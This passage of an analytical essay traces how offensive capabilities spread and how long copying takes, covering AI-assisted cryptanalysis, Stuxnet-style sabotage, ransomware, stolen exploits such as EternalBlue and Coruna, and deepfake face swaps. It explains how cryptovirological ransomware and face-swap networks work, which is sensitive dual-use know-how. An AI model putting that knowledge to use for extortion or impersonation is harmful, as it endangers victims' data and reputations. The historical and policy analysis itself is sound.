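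One attack was on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. In about 60 hours, Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that shortens the search for a key. The person operating the model was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. The attack cuts the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The versions meant for real use are still impractical to break. The cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts one of them at no more than 108 bits of security, down from 128.

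The other attack was on a version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES, weakened from ten rounds to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks but still impractical, because the target would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Aumasson thinks Mythos Preview's failure to find a stronger attack is perhaps more significant than the attack itself. The model took a week to produce the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. The model also sped up attacks on SHA-1, a hash function that many systems used after MD5, by a factor of less than ten.

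Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry, and published on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). The following month, a single researcher used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions, including a hash that gives two readable messages of equal length the same fingerprint (Naskrecki, 2026, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*). People outside the leading companies could thus already use AI for cryptanalysis, at least against less-studied targets.

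In November Anthropic found a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers. It shared drafts with the government and independent cryptographers on 16 November and published two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, concludes that the attack is vastly slower against the standards as people use them than older attacks, which are already far from practical. The group expects improvements but does not know whether they will make the attack practical.

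Anthropic and OpenAI have been much more secretive about weaknesses in cryptography already in use. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some current systems but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to the new standards. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

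Outsiders quickly began to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of public-key cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than believed. The companies have not confirmed this. If he is right, rival researchers could also learn where to look from the advice to defenders.

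The joint statement dates the discoveries only to "recent months", so outsiders cannot calculate the replication lag between the two companies. If they found the same weaknesses, the lag was probably a matter of months. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, and the government asked the companies to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' research and use it to break encryption.

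Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Most organisations will probably take longer, judging by how many were still using 512-bit keys in 2015. Until they finish, they will depend on nobody else finding or stealing the methods.

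## Slow spread in malware: industrial sabotage and ransomware

Malware provides the strongest evidence that some software capabilities spread slowly. Criminals copied one part of the Stuxnet worm within weeks of its discovery in 2010, but years passed before anyone else was known to have sabotaged industrial equipment with software. Ransomware became a profitable crime seventeen years after the method was published.

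### Stuxnet and its shortcut exploit

The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. Stuxnet is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where it took over industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and changed the speed of the centrifuges to break them. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) describes an earlier version that closed valves instead. Lewis (2020) cites leaks that attribute Stuxnet to American and Israeli intelligence agencies.

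Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) thought Stuxnet could be the cause, although this centrifuge model often broke anyway. The control-systems engineer Ralph Langner estimates in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back by two years.

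Stuxnet had to spread between Windows computers to reach the controllers, and it did so partly by exploiting a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. Virus Bulletin's *Chim Chymine* (2010) dates the first experiments with the same flaw in other worms to 20 July, 33 days after VirusBlokAda's report and four days after Microsoft's public warning. On 22 July ESET's *New malicious LNKs* (2010) announced two malware families that used it, one of which installed a program to record keystrokes. By 26 July Zeus, a well-known tool for robbing bank accounts, was using it too, according to *LNK Vulnerability* (Sean, 2010). Microsoft fixed the flaw on 2 August, but eWeek's *Malware Writers Targeted Patched Windows Shortcut Bug in August* reports that three of the twenty most common malicious programs that month still exploited it.

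The five weeks measure how quickly publicity made a little-known trick common, but some criminals already knew of the flaw. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) records that a variant of Zlob, an ordinary criminal program, was using it in November 2008, about sixteen months before Stuxnet did.

Nobody is known to have reused Stuxnet's sabotage code, although it was just as easy to obtain. By late September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, about 40% of them outside Iran, and each held a working copy of the code.

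### Later attacks on industrial equipment

| Date | Tool or attack | Suspected actor | Effect | Time since Stuxnet's discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Industroyer | Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence | Cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour | 6½ years |
| June and August 2017 | Triton | A Russian government research institute | Shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant | 7 years |
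| April 2022 | Pipedream | An unnamed state | None, because defenders found it before anyone used it | Nearly 12 years |
| January 2024 | FrostyGoop | Unknown | Cut heating to about 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for two days | 13½ years |
| October and November 2026 | Attacks on refrigeration | Unconfirmed, possibly Iran | Spoiled food in Europe and the UK | 16 years |

Sandworm had already cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but its hackers had to take over operators' screens and open circuit breakers by hand. Industroyer opened the breakers automatically. Its makers apparently also meant to disable protective devices so that restoring power would damage equipment, but this failed. Ukrainian defenders stopped a new version of Industroyer in April 2022.

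Triton targeted the system that shuts a plant down when conditions become dangerous. With that system disabled, an accident could have killed people. The attackers triggered a shutdown by mistake, which led investigators to the malware.

Neither tool is known to have destroyed machinery, which Stuxnet apparently did. If replication requires such destruction, the lag is uncertain. Germany's cybersecurity agency reported in December 2014 that hackers had badly damaged a blast furnace, but it did not name the steelworks. In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published video of a fire at an Iranian steel mill and claimed to have caused it. Many analysts link that group to Israel. If they are right, the incident involved one of Stuxnet's probable makers and does not show that the capability had spread to anyone else.

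### What the copiers lacked

Langner divides an attack like Stuxnet into three layers: the ordinary computers through which it spreads, the controllers it manipulates, and the machinery it damages. The shortcut exploit belonged to the first layer and worked on almost any Windows computer. Attacking the other two layers required resources that did not come with the code.

One was engineering knowledge. Iran's centrifuges failed so often that its engineers had built an unusual system of valves to isolate the broken ones and release excess pressure. The early version of Stuxnet used this system to sabotage the plant. Langner argues that the attackers could not have learned enough about the valves just by studying the plant's computers and network traffic. He suspects they had help from people who had earlier sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme with faulty parts.

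Attackers also need somewhere to test an attack. Symantec's researchers thought Stuxnet's makers must have built a copy of the target's control system, and the *New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type. Writing the code was cheap by comparison. Symantec estimated that it took five to ten core developers six months, or two and a half to five person-years, which a successful criminal gang could afford. Schneier gives a similar figure of eight to ten people, but adds the cost of the test laboratory and of intelligence on the target.

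Industrial control systems were harder to access when Stuxnet was made than they often are now. The computers used to program controllers were rarely connected to the internet, so Stuxnet probably entered on a removable drive or through a contractor. Its makers also stole digital certificates from two companies to make their files look legitimate.

Most hackers also had no motive to copy the sabotage. Criminals earn nothing by breaking a centrifuge, and as Schneier points out, an extortionist would threaten sabotage before committing it. States have a motive mainly during conflicts, which fits Sandworm's repeated attacks on Ukraine.

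Experts disagreed early on about how much these obstacles would matter. Langner expected copycats because he thought Stuxnet's tactics would work against other targets and did not require a state's resources. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the difficulty of building such weapons slightly favoured strong actors over weak ones. Events up to 2022 support Lindsay, since the main suspects were all states and both Industroyer and Triton partly failed.

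The attacks of 2026 look more like what Langner expected. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by the security company Palo Alto Networks on an Iran-linked group. In 2023 the group put slogans on operators' screens. It has since learned to rewrite controllers' programs and falsify the readings operators see, which Stuxnet's early version also did. It needed no zero-day, because the controllers were reachable from the internet, and it used the manufacturers' own engineering software. Its targets include American water utilities and the British energy sector. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) reports that the group has expanded from one manufacturer's equipment to several.

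AI may be making engineering knowledge easier to get. In August the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others warned that hackers were using AI against Siemens controllers, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*. An attacker with this help would still need access to a target and a reason to attack it.

Some targets require little engineering knowledge. Bosch (2026) reports in *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* that an attack in October disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets. DomainTools Investigations' *Cold Trajectory* (2026), which is tagged "Iran", describes a wider wave of attacks that raised temperatures in commercial refrigerators across Europe and the UK and affected blood banks. Attackers need specialists to wreck a centrifuge without the operators noticing, but not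 to know that food spoils when it gets warm. The long delay after Stuxnet is therefore better evidence about complex targets than about industrial equipment in general.

### Sabotage tools that stayed hidden

Except for Pipedream, the table dates each tool by its use in an attack, and the makers may have had it for years before that. Pipedream is at least one known case of a sabotage toolkit that defenders found before its makers had used it. If another state had built a tool as capable as Stuxnet by 2012 and never used it, the true replication lag would be two years. The mistakes in Industroyer and Triton suggest that Russia, at least, had not mastered the capability long before it attacked. There is no comparable evidence about states that have never been caught.

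Sabotage malware of Stuxnet's kind existed as early as 2005. In April 2026 SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) described malware from that year that secretly altered the results of engineering simulations. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) found that it interfered only with simulated explosions, and only once the density of the material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only when compressed in an implosion bomb, so the target was almost certainly nuclear weapons research. The malware had hooks for up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that its operators updated it for years.

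In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) writes that the malware was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was deployed against Iran. Someone uploaded one of its components to VirusTotal, a public malware-checking service, nearly a decade before SentinelOne explained it, and hardly any antivirus programs flagged it. VirusTotal also received a sample of an early version of Stuxnet in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time.

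Fast16 corrupted calculations rather than controlling machinery, so its capability differs from Stuxnet's. If any software sabotage of physical projects counts, the first demonstration moves back to 2005 and the lag to Industroyer grows to eleven years. Symantec does not know whether a modern version of Fast16 exists.

### Ransomware before CryptoLocker

Ransomware is software that makes a victim's files unreadable so that an attacker can demand payment to restore them. The first well-known attempt was the AIDS Trojan of 1989. Joseph Popp, an American biologist, mailed about 20,000 floppy disks containing a program that was presented as a way to assess the user's risk of AIDS. The program later scrambled the names of the user's files and displayed a demand for $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama. Specialists could undo the damage because the program contained its own key. The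 police arrested Popp, but a court found him unfit to stand trial.

Young and Yung's *Cryptovirology* (1996) removed the technical weakness by using public-key encryption. Their malware contains only the attacker's public key. It encrypts the files with a random key, encrypts that key with the public key, and erases the unencrypted key. The victim sends the encrypted key to the attacker with the ransom, and the attacker decrypts it with the private key. Victims cannot recover their files by studying the malware, because it never contained the private key, and one victim's key does not unlock another's files.

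Young and Yung tested a virus of this kind on a Macintosh, and the attack took twelve seconds. They published the idea without the code and recommended backups as a defence. In a retrospective also called *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (2017) recall that some experts thought the attack had no advantage over deleting the victim's files, and others insisted that nobody would pay.

Criminals first used the method about ten years after the paper. In 2006 a program called Gpcode began encrypting files with RSA, at first with keys so short that the antivirus company Kaspersky could break them. A 2008 version used a 1,024-bit key, which Kaspersky could not break, but it did not securely delete the original files, so victims could often recover them.

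CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, avoided these errors and made money from the method on a large scale. According to the US Justice Department, it infected more than 234,000 computers, and victims paid $27 million in ransoms in the first two months. The replication lag was thus about ten years, and large-scale criminal use began after seventeen. By about 2015, criminals without technical skill could rent ransomware from its developers, so the mass-use lag was roughly nineteen years.

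### Were criminals waiting for Bitcoin?

A common explanation for the delay is that criminals had no safe way to collect ransoms. According to Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life*, they lacked communication that the authorities could not easily monitor, which the Tor network provided from 2004, and payments outside financial regulation, which came with cryptocurrencies. Young and Yung expected in their 1996 paper that attackers would extort electronic money once it existed, which partly supports this explanation.

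Earlier attempts show that this explanation is incomplete. Gpcode's makers took payment through e-gold and Liberty Reserve, digital currencies that did little to check users' identities, and later through prepaid vouchers. According to Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga*, "blockers" were the dominant form of ransomware between 2007 and 2010. They locked the screen without encrypting anything, and many collected ransoms through premium-rate text messages. Criminals could therefore get paid before Bitcoin was in use. The lack of a payment system also cannot explain why they preferred blockers to encryption, because both needed a way to collect ransoms. Blockers were easier to write, and they worked well enough until users learned to remove them.

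Bitcoin's arrival doesn't fully explain the timing of ransomware's spread either. Bitcoin began operating in January 2009, more than four and a half years before CryptoLocker, which also accepted prepaid vouchers.

The older payment methods did limit how much criminals could demand. Phone companies kept a share of each premium-rate message, vouchers had a maximum value, and the US government prosecuted e-gold and Liberty Reserve, shutting down the latter four months before CryptoLocker appeared. Bitcoin payments had no such limit, and in 2016 a Hollywood hospital paid $17,000 in bitcoin to get its systems back, which would have been difficult with vouchers. Better payment systems probably explain why ransomware grew so large after 2013, but not why it took so long to start.

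Other changes in the same period also made ransomware more practical. In 1995 the typical home computer was online only when its owner dialled in, so malware spread slowly, and most people kept little on their computers that was worth a ransom. By 2013 far more computers were permanently connected, and CryptoLocker's operators could deliver it through Gameover Zeus, a network of infected computers already used to steal from bank accounts. These changes happened together and only once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

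In 2017 Young and Yung cited an estimate that ransomware earned $1 billion a year. That May, the WannaCry worm, which spread using an exploit stolen from the NSA, locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries.

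## Stolen and resold exploits: EternalBlue and Coruna

WannaCry spread with an exploit called EternalBlue. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, and EternalBlue let an attacker take over a Windows computer across a network without its user doing anything. It came from the Equation Group, a hacking group that security researchers believe is a unit of the NSA. WannaCry's makers could download working exploit code, so they did not have to find the flaw or work out how to exploit it. Unlike Stuxnet's sabotage code, EternalBlue also required no knowledge of the target, because it worked on almost any Windows computer that lacked a particular update.

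Exploits reach new owners through theft, resale, and capture, in which the target of an attack recovers the code used against it. The Equation Group's tools and Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits, show how long each route can take.

### From the Equation Group to WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction a collection of Equation Group tools. It published samples over the following months and on 14 April 2017 released a large cache that anyone could download. The cache contained EternalBlue, two related exploits called EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. It also included FuzzBunch, a program for managing the other tools. Microsoft had fixed the flaws behind the three exploits a month earlier.

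| Event | Date | Relative to Microsoft's patch | Relative to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known use of Equation Group tools by Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group | 31 March 2016 | 348 days before | 379 days before |
| Microsoft's patch | 14 March 2017 | | 31 days before |
| The Shadow Brokers' release | 14 April 2017 | 31 days after | |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 59 days after | 28 days after |
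| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 105 days after | 74 days after |

WannaCry spread worldwide within four weeks of EternalBlue becoming available for anyone to download. Although that attack made the danger widely known, many computers still lacked the update 46 days later, when NotPetya, a worm that looked like ransomware but destroyed data, began to spread. NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to reach updated computers on the same network, so one computer without the update could endanger the rest.

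The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, so neither attack shows what people without skill or money could do. Ordinary criminals probably started using the leaked tools at about the same time, since Symantec has described many attackers rushing to use them. The NSA has never said when it first had EternalBlue, so the open-release lag and the time the agency had the exploit to itself are both unknown.

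### Copies made before the leak

The Equation Group had lost exclusive control of some tools more than a year before the release. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes how the Buckeye group attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. Buckeye installed its own version of DoublePulsar by exploiting two zero-days, Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. EternalRomance and EternalSynergy also relied on one of these flaws, and Buckeye used the other for a step that the Equation Group's exploits performed differently.

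Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools. It suggests Buckeye may have rebuilt them from captured network traffic, perhaps after observing an Equation Group attack. It finds less support for a break-in at a poorly secured Equation Group server or a leak by an insider.

Several details fit the capture theory. An attack sends the exploit and the backdoor to the victim's computer, but FuzzBunch, the software that manages them, stays with the attacker, and Buckeye never used it. Buckeye also replaced part of the exploit, which it would have had less reason to do if it had the complete version. Its copy of DoublePulsar could attack newer versions of Windows than the copy the Shadow Brokers published could, so it probably came from somewhere else. But an insider who passed on only a few files could have left much the same evidence.

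In another case, the copiers had the files themselves. Itkin and Cohen (2021), in *The Story of Jian*, examined an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to a different Chinese group, APT31. The exploit, which they call Jian, gave an intruder already on a Windows computer full control of it. Jian gathered many details about the computer's version of Windows but used only three, so they suspected that it came from a larger toolkit. They searched for other programs with the same table of settings and found two files from the Shadow Brokers' release, one of which exploited the same flaw as Jian.

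The leaked toolkit dates from mid-2013 and APT31's copy from October 2014, so the replication lag was about fifteen months, or longer if the Equation Group had the exploit before 2013. Itkin and Cohen have strong evidence that APT31 worked from the original files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, after the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin reported an attack that used it. By then, APT31 had had the exploit for almost two and a half years and may have used it against a target in the United States, the country that built it.

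These lags measure copying, which is usually easier than independent discovery. GCHQ could keep public-key encryption from outsiders by not using it, so academics had to invent it themselves. But attackers have to send an exploit to their targets to benefit from it, and a skilled target may keep a copy.

This kind of copying can also stay hidden for years. Symantec published its findings about Buckeye in 2019, three years after the first attack, and the public learned where Jian came from more than six years after APT31 made it. A 2018 list of exploits known to have spread would have omitted both cases.

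### Coruna's three groups of users

Coruna contains 23 iPhone exploits, which its developers combined into five chains. A chain exploits several flaws in sequence, because a single flaw is rarely enough to take over a phone. The victim only has to open a web page for the attack to run.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit through three groups of users in 2025:

- In February, Google's researchers captured parts of it in an attack by a customer of a surveillance company.
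- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group put the same exploits on many Ukrainian websites, but attacked only selected iPhone users in one region.
- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using the whole kit on a very large set of fake websites, mostly about finance. They attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, wherever its owner was.

Coruna took about ten months to pass from its first known user to criminals who attacked indiscriminately. CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026) cites an estimate by iVerify, a mobile security company, that at least 42,000 devices were affected. iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole called it a potential "EternalBlue moment".

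The criminals seem to have added little except the program that the exploits installed. The exploits came with detailed documentation in fluent English, whereas this program wrote its log messages in Chinese. It searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details, which a surveillance company's customers don't usually want. Google does not know how the kit changed hands but thinks there is an active market for "second hand" exploits.

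### Who made Coruna, and how it got out

The best evidence of Coruna's origin comes from its code. Two of its exploits use flaws that were also used in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' phones in 2023. That overlap proves little by itself, because details of both flaws were public and other researchers had written exploits for them.

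Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) compares the code and reports that the kit contains an updated version of the exploit used in Triangulation. Four more exploits in the kit share code with it, and the developers wrote two of these after the Triangulation campaign was exposed. Kaspersky concludes that Coruna is a later version of the same framework, not a collection of unrelated parts.

The country the developers worked for is less certain. Russian officials blamed the NSA for Triangulation, and the agency declined to comment. Kaspersky names no country. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) says the maker was "very likely the United States". Cole told CyberScoop that the code was superb and that its comments contained the sort of inside jokes an American defence programmer would make. Cole knows that industry well, but this is an impression, and an Australian or British team could have written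 similar comments.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Peter Williams, an Australian and former general manager of Trenchant, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. Trenchant is a part of the defence contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools only to the US government and its allies. An American court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison a week before Google published its findings.

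The broker, Operation Zero, signed a separate contract with Williams for each tool and promised him more than $4 million in total. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the terms, which included extra payments if the code kept working. The first exploit sold for about $240,000 in 2022, and a contract from December 2023 was worth $2 million. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, it had Williams oversee the internal investigation, and he continued selling until June 2025.

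Williams soon lost control of what he had sold. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. The US Treasury says that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom it has not named.

Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, writes that Coruna has been "directly tied" to Williams, but does not explain the evidence. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention Coruna, and Google says it is unclear how the kit spread. The dates are compatible, because Williams was selling exploits from April 2022 to June 2025 and Coruna's newest exploits date from about the end of 2023. Williams is a plausible source, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that Coruna and Triangulation share a developer.

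### Attacks on phones that had missed updates

Apple had fixed most of the flaws that Coruna exploits before Google first saw the kit. Google lists a fix for 18 of the 23 exploits, all in versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, released by May 2024. It gives no fix date for the other five, but these help only an attacker who has already got into the phone's browser. On 22 January 2024, Apple fixed the newest of the flaws the kit used to get into the browser, so the criminals who used the kit in late 2025 could attack only phones that had gone almost two years without that update.

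Kaspersky infers from the kit's version checks that its developers last updated it when iOS 17.2 was current, in December 2023. At that time it would have worked on fully updated iPhones. The code took about two years to reach criminals, and it was much less useful to them than it had been to its makers because most of the iPhones it could once attack were no longer vulnerable.

Unlike the other capabilities discussed so far, an exploit loses value as people install updates. A code-breaking method, for example, gets cheaper to use as computers improve. The falling value of exploits probably helps to explain the second-hand market, since a government that wants to spy on careful people has little use for an exploit that Apple has fixed, but a thief can still make money from people who haven't installed the update. Updates also give software makers a remedy for stolen exploits, while AI developers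 have no equivalent for leaked model weights.

The fix works only if people install the updates. In 2026 criminals used online advertisements to spread Coruna and DarkSword, a newer kit for phones running later versions of iOS. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked one such operation to more than 480 web domains between May and November, with targets in over 47 countries. The operators had not written the kits and contributed mainly skill in buying and disguising advertisements. By then attackers did not need to know how to find flaws or write exploits, so the mass-use lag was roughly two to two and a half years from the end of 2023.

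The operators were also trying to extend the kits. A selection program they had left exposed listed exploits for phones that Coruna and DarkSword could not attack, but the files for those exploits were missing. Google had warned that several groups now had advanced techniques they could combine with newly discovered flaws. If those groups succeed, the techniques will remain useful even where Apple's updates stop the 23 exploits.

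It is hard to say how many people the kits have affected. In November 2026 iVerify reported 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 scans by consumers, and Smalley writes that criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about three quarters of the company's detections. In 2024, when state spying was thought to dominate, iVerify had found 2.5 infections per 1,000 phones, but many of its users then had reason to suspect that someone was spying on them. People choose to run these scans and iVerify sells protection against spyware, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for iPhones in general. The change in who carries out the attacks is better evidence of spread than the change in the rate.

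Defences built for rare, targeted attacks missed many of the new victims. Apple warns people it believes are targets of advanced spyware, but *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) reports that iVerify saw no such warning for any phone infected with either kit. On 30 November, WhatsApp announced that it would require users of vulnerable iPhones to update iOS to keep using the app. *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives Coruna and DarkSword as the likely reason, although WhatsApp named neither.

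### What "time to exploit" measures

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reports that the mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* estimates it at −7 days for 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). This measure is easy to mistake for the speed at which exploits spread.

The figure is the mean number of days from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes, with exploitation before the patch counted as negative. Kutscher takes the 2025 figure to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch", but the mean alone cannot show this, because a few flaws that attackers exploited long before the patch can pull it below zero. For example, if the values for five flaws were −60, −5, 2, 8 and 20, the mean would be −7 days, even though attackers exploited three of the five only after the patch.

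A fall in the mean can have several causes. Attackers may be getting faster at finding flaws by studying the patches that fix them, which AI models can now help them do. Attackers may also be using more zero-days, or software makers may be taking longer to fix them. Investigators may have become better at detecting early attacks. The figure also covers only flaws known to have been exploited, so it does not give the typical time before attackers exploit a newly discovered flaw.

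None of these changes would show how quickly an exploit passes from one group to another, because the count stops at the first known attack. The flaw that both Buckeye and EternalRomance exploited would score −348 days whether or not the Shadow Brokers had released anything. The score would have been different if calculated in 2017, because Symantec had not yet discovered Buckeye's attacks.

The newest of Coruna's browser flaws would also score below zero, since attackers began exploiting it before Apple released a patch. The criminals' fake financial websites appeared nearly two years after that patch. A company can use Mandiant's figure to decide how quickly to install updates, but not to estimate how long an old exploit will keep spreading to new users.

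## Deepfakes: face swaps, cloned voices and generated video

A stolen exploit becomes less useful as people install updates, but updates can't stop a program from imitating someone's face or voice. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture, recording or video of someone doing or saying something they never did. The tools that make deepfakes also have ordinary uses. Justus Thies, who developed one of the first, suggested several in an interview with his German university, FAU's *Researchers present facial manipulation software* (2016), including dubbing films, video calls with interpreters, and exercises for stroke patients with facial paralysis.

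### How a face swap works

The program that gave deepfakes their name replaces one person's face with another's. Suppose a film studio wants to put an actor's face on a stunt double. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, describe the original method, which uses one encoder and two decoders, all of them neural networks:

1. The encoder compresses each picture of either face into a short list of numbers.
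2. One decoder learns to rebuild the actor's pictures from these numbers, and the other learns to rebuild the double's.
3. Training adjusts all three networks until the rebuilt pictures closely match the originals. Because both decoders depend on the same encoder, the numbers come to describe what the two sets of pictures share, such as pose, expression and lighting. Each decoder supplies the features of its own person.
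4. To make the swap, the program passes a frame showing the double through the encoder and then through the actor's decoder. This produces the actor's face with the double's expression, which the program pastes into the frame.

The swapped face is D(E(x)), where x is the picture of the double, E is the encoder and D is the actor's decoder.

In 2018, each pair of people needed its own training run, which took many hours on a gaming computer and typically hundreds of pictures. The need for pictures limited who could become a target, since celebrities had thousands online and most private people did not. Later methods removed this limit. In August 2024, a free program called Deep-Live-Cam could swap a face into live webcam video using a single photograph, according to Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*.

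### From the laboratory to Reddit

*Face2Face* (2016) describes the system that Thies and his team presented in June 2016. It let an actor in front of an ordinary webcam control the face of someone in an existing video in real time. Thies acknowledged in the interview that the risk of manipulation was high, but pointed out that people had long been able to edit video convincingly.

A year later, Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman trained a network on many hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses to predict his mouth shape from his voice (*Synthesizing Obama*, 2017). They could then alter a video of him so that he appeared to speak the words from a different recording. The University of Washington announced the work on 11 July (*Lip-syncing Obama*, 2017).

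Less than four months after that, on 2 November 2017, a forum for face-swapped videos called "deepfakes" opened on Reddit, according to Anderson of Stanford University. It took its name from a user who posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. By mid-January 2018 forum members had made FakeApp, a program that let people swap faces without writing code, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018). By March people had downloaded it more than 120,000 times.

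Reddit banned the forum in February. It had 91,000 subscribers at the time, according to Nextgov's *Google Gave the World Powerful AI Tools* (2018). The ban came too late to stop the software from spreading. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) dates the open-source program FaceSwap to 2017 and its offshoot DeepFaceLab to 2018. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that many forum members moved to a site called MrDeepFakes, and that DeepFaceLab's page sent users there for technical help.

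The Reddit user did not copy either laboratory's system. FakeApp ran on TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning library, and the face-swapping network contains none of the three-dimensional face modelling that Face2Face depends on. Face2Face also keeps a person's identity and changes the expression, whereas a face swap does the reverse. The seventeen months from Face2Face to the forum are therefore the time it took to reach a similar result, a believable video of something that never happened. The lag is shorter if counted from the first face swap by neural network, which Korshunova and colleagues described in late 2016. It is about thirteen years if counted from a 2004 system that swapped faces in still photographs and needed a person to mark the facial features.

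### Faces of people who do not exist

StyleGAN, NVIDIA's face generator, generates images of new faces. NVIDIA released the code two months after the paper. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Each improves by competing with the other. NVIDIA also published a trained model, so users did not have to train their own, and websites soon offered the faces for free.

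Such faces are useful for fake social media profiles because an image search will not lead to a real person whose photo was stolen. In June 2019, four months after the code release, *Experts* (Satter, 2019) described a LinkedIn profile for a "Katie Jones", who claimed to work at a leading think tank and had connected with a deputy assistant secretary of state. Experts thought her face was AI-generated and that a spy was behind the profile.

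*#OperationFFS* (Nimmo, Eib and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that Facebook linked to the Epoch Media Group, a publisher, and acted against on 20 December 2019. Dozens of the network's accounts used pictures of AI-generated faces, and DFRLab, which took part in the research, knew of no earlier use on that scale. In 2022, more than two-thirds of the influence operations that Facebook's parent company removed used such pictures, according to OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022).

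### Voices, images and video

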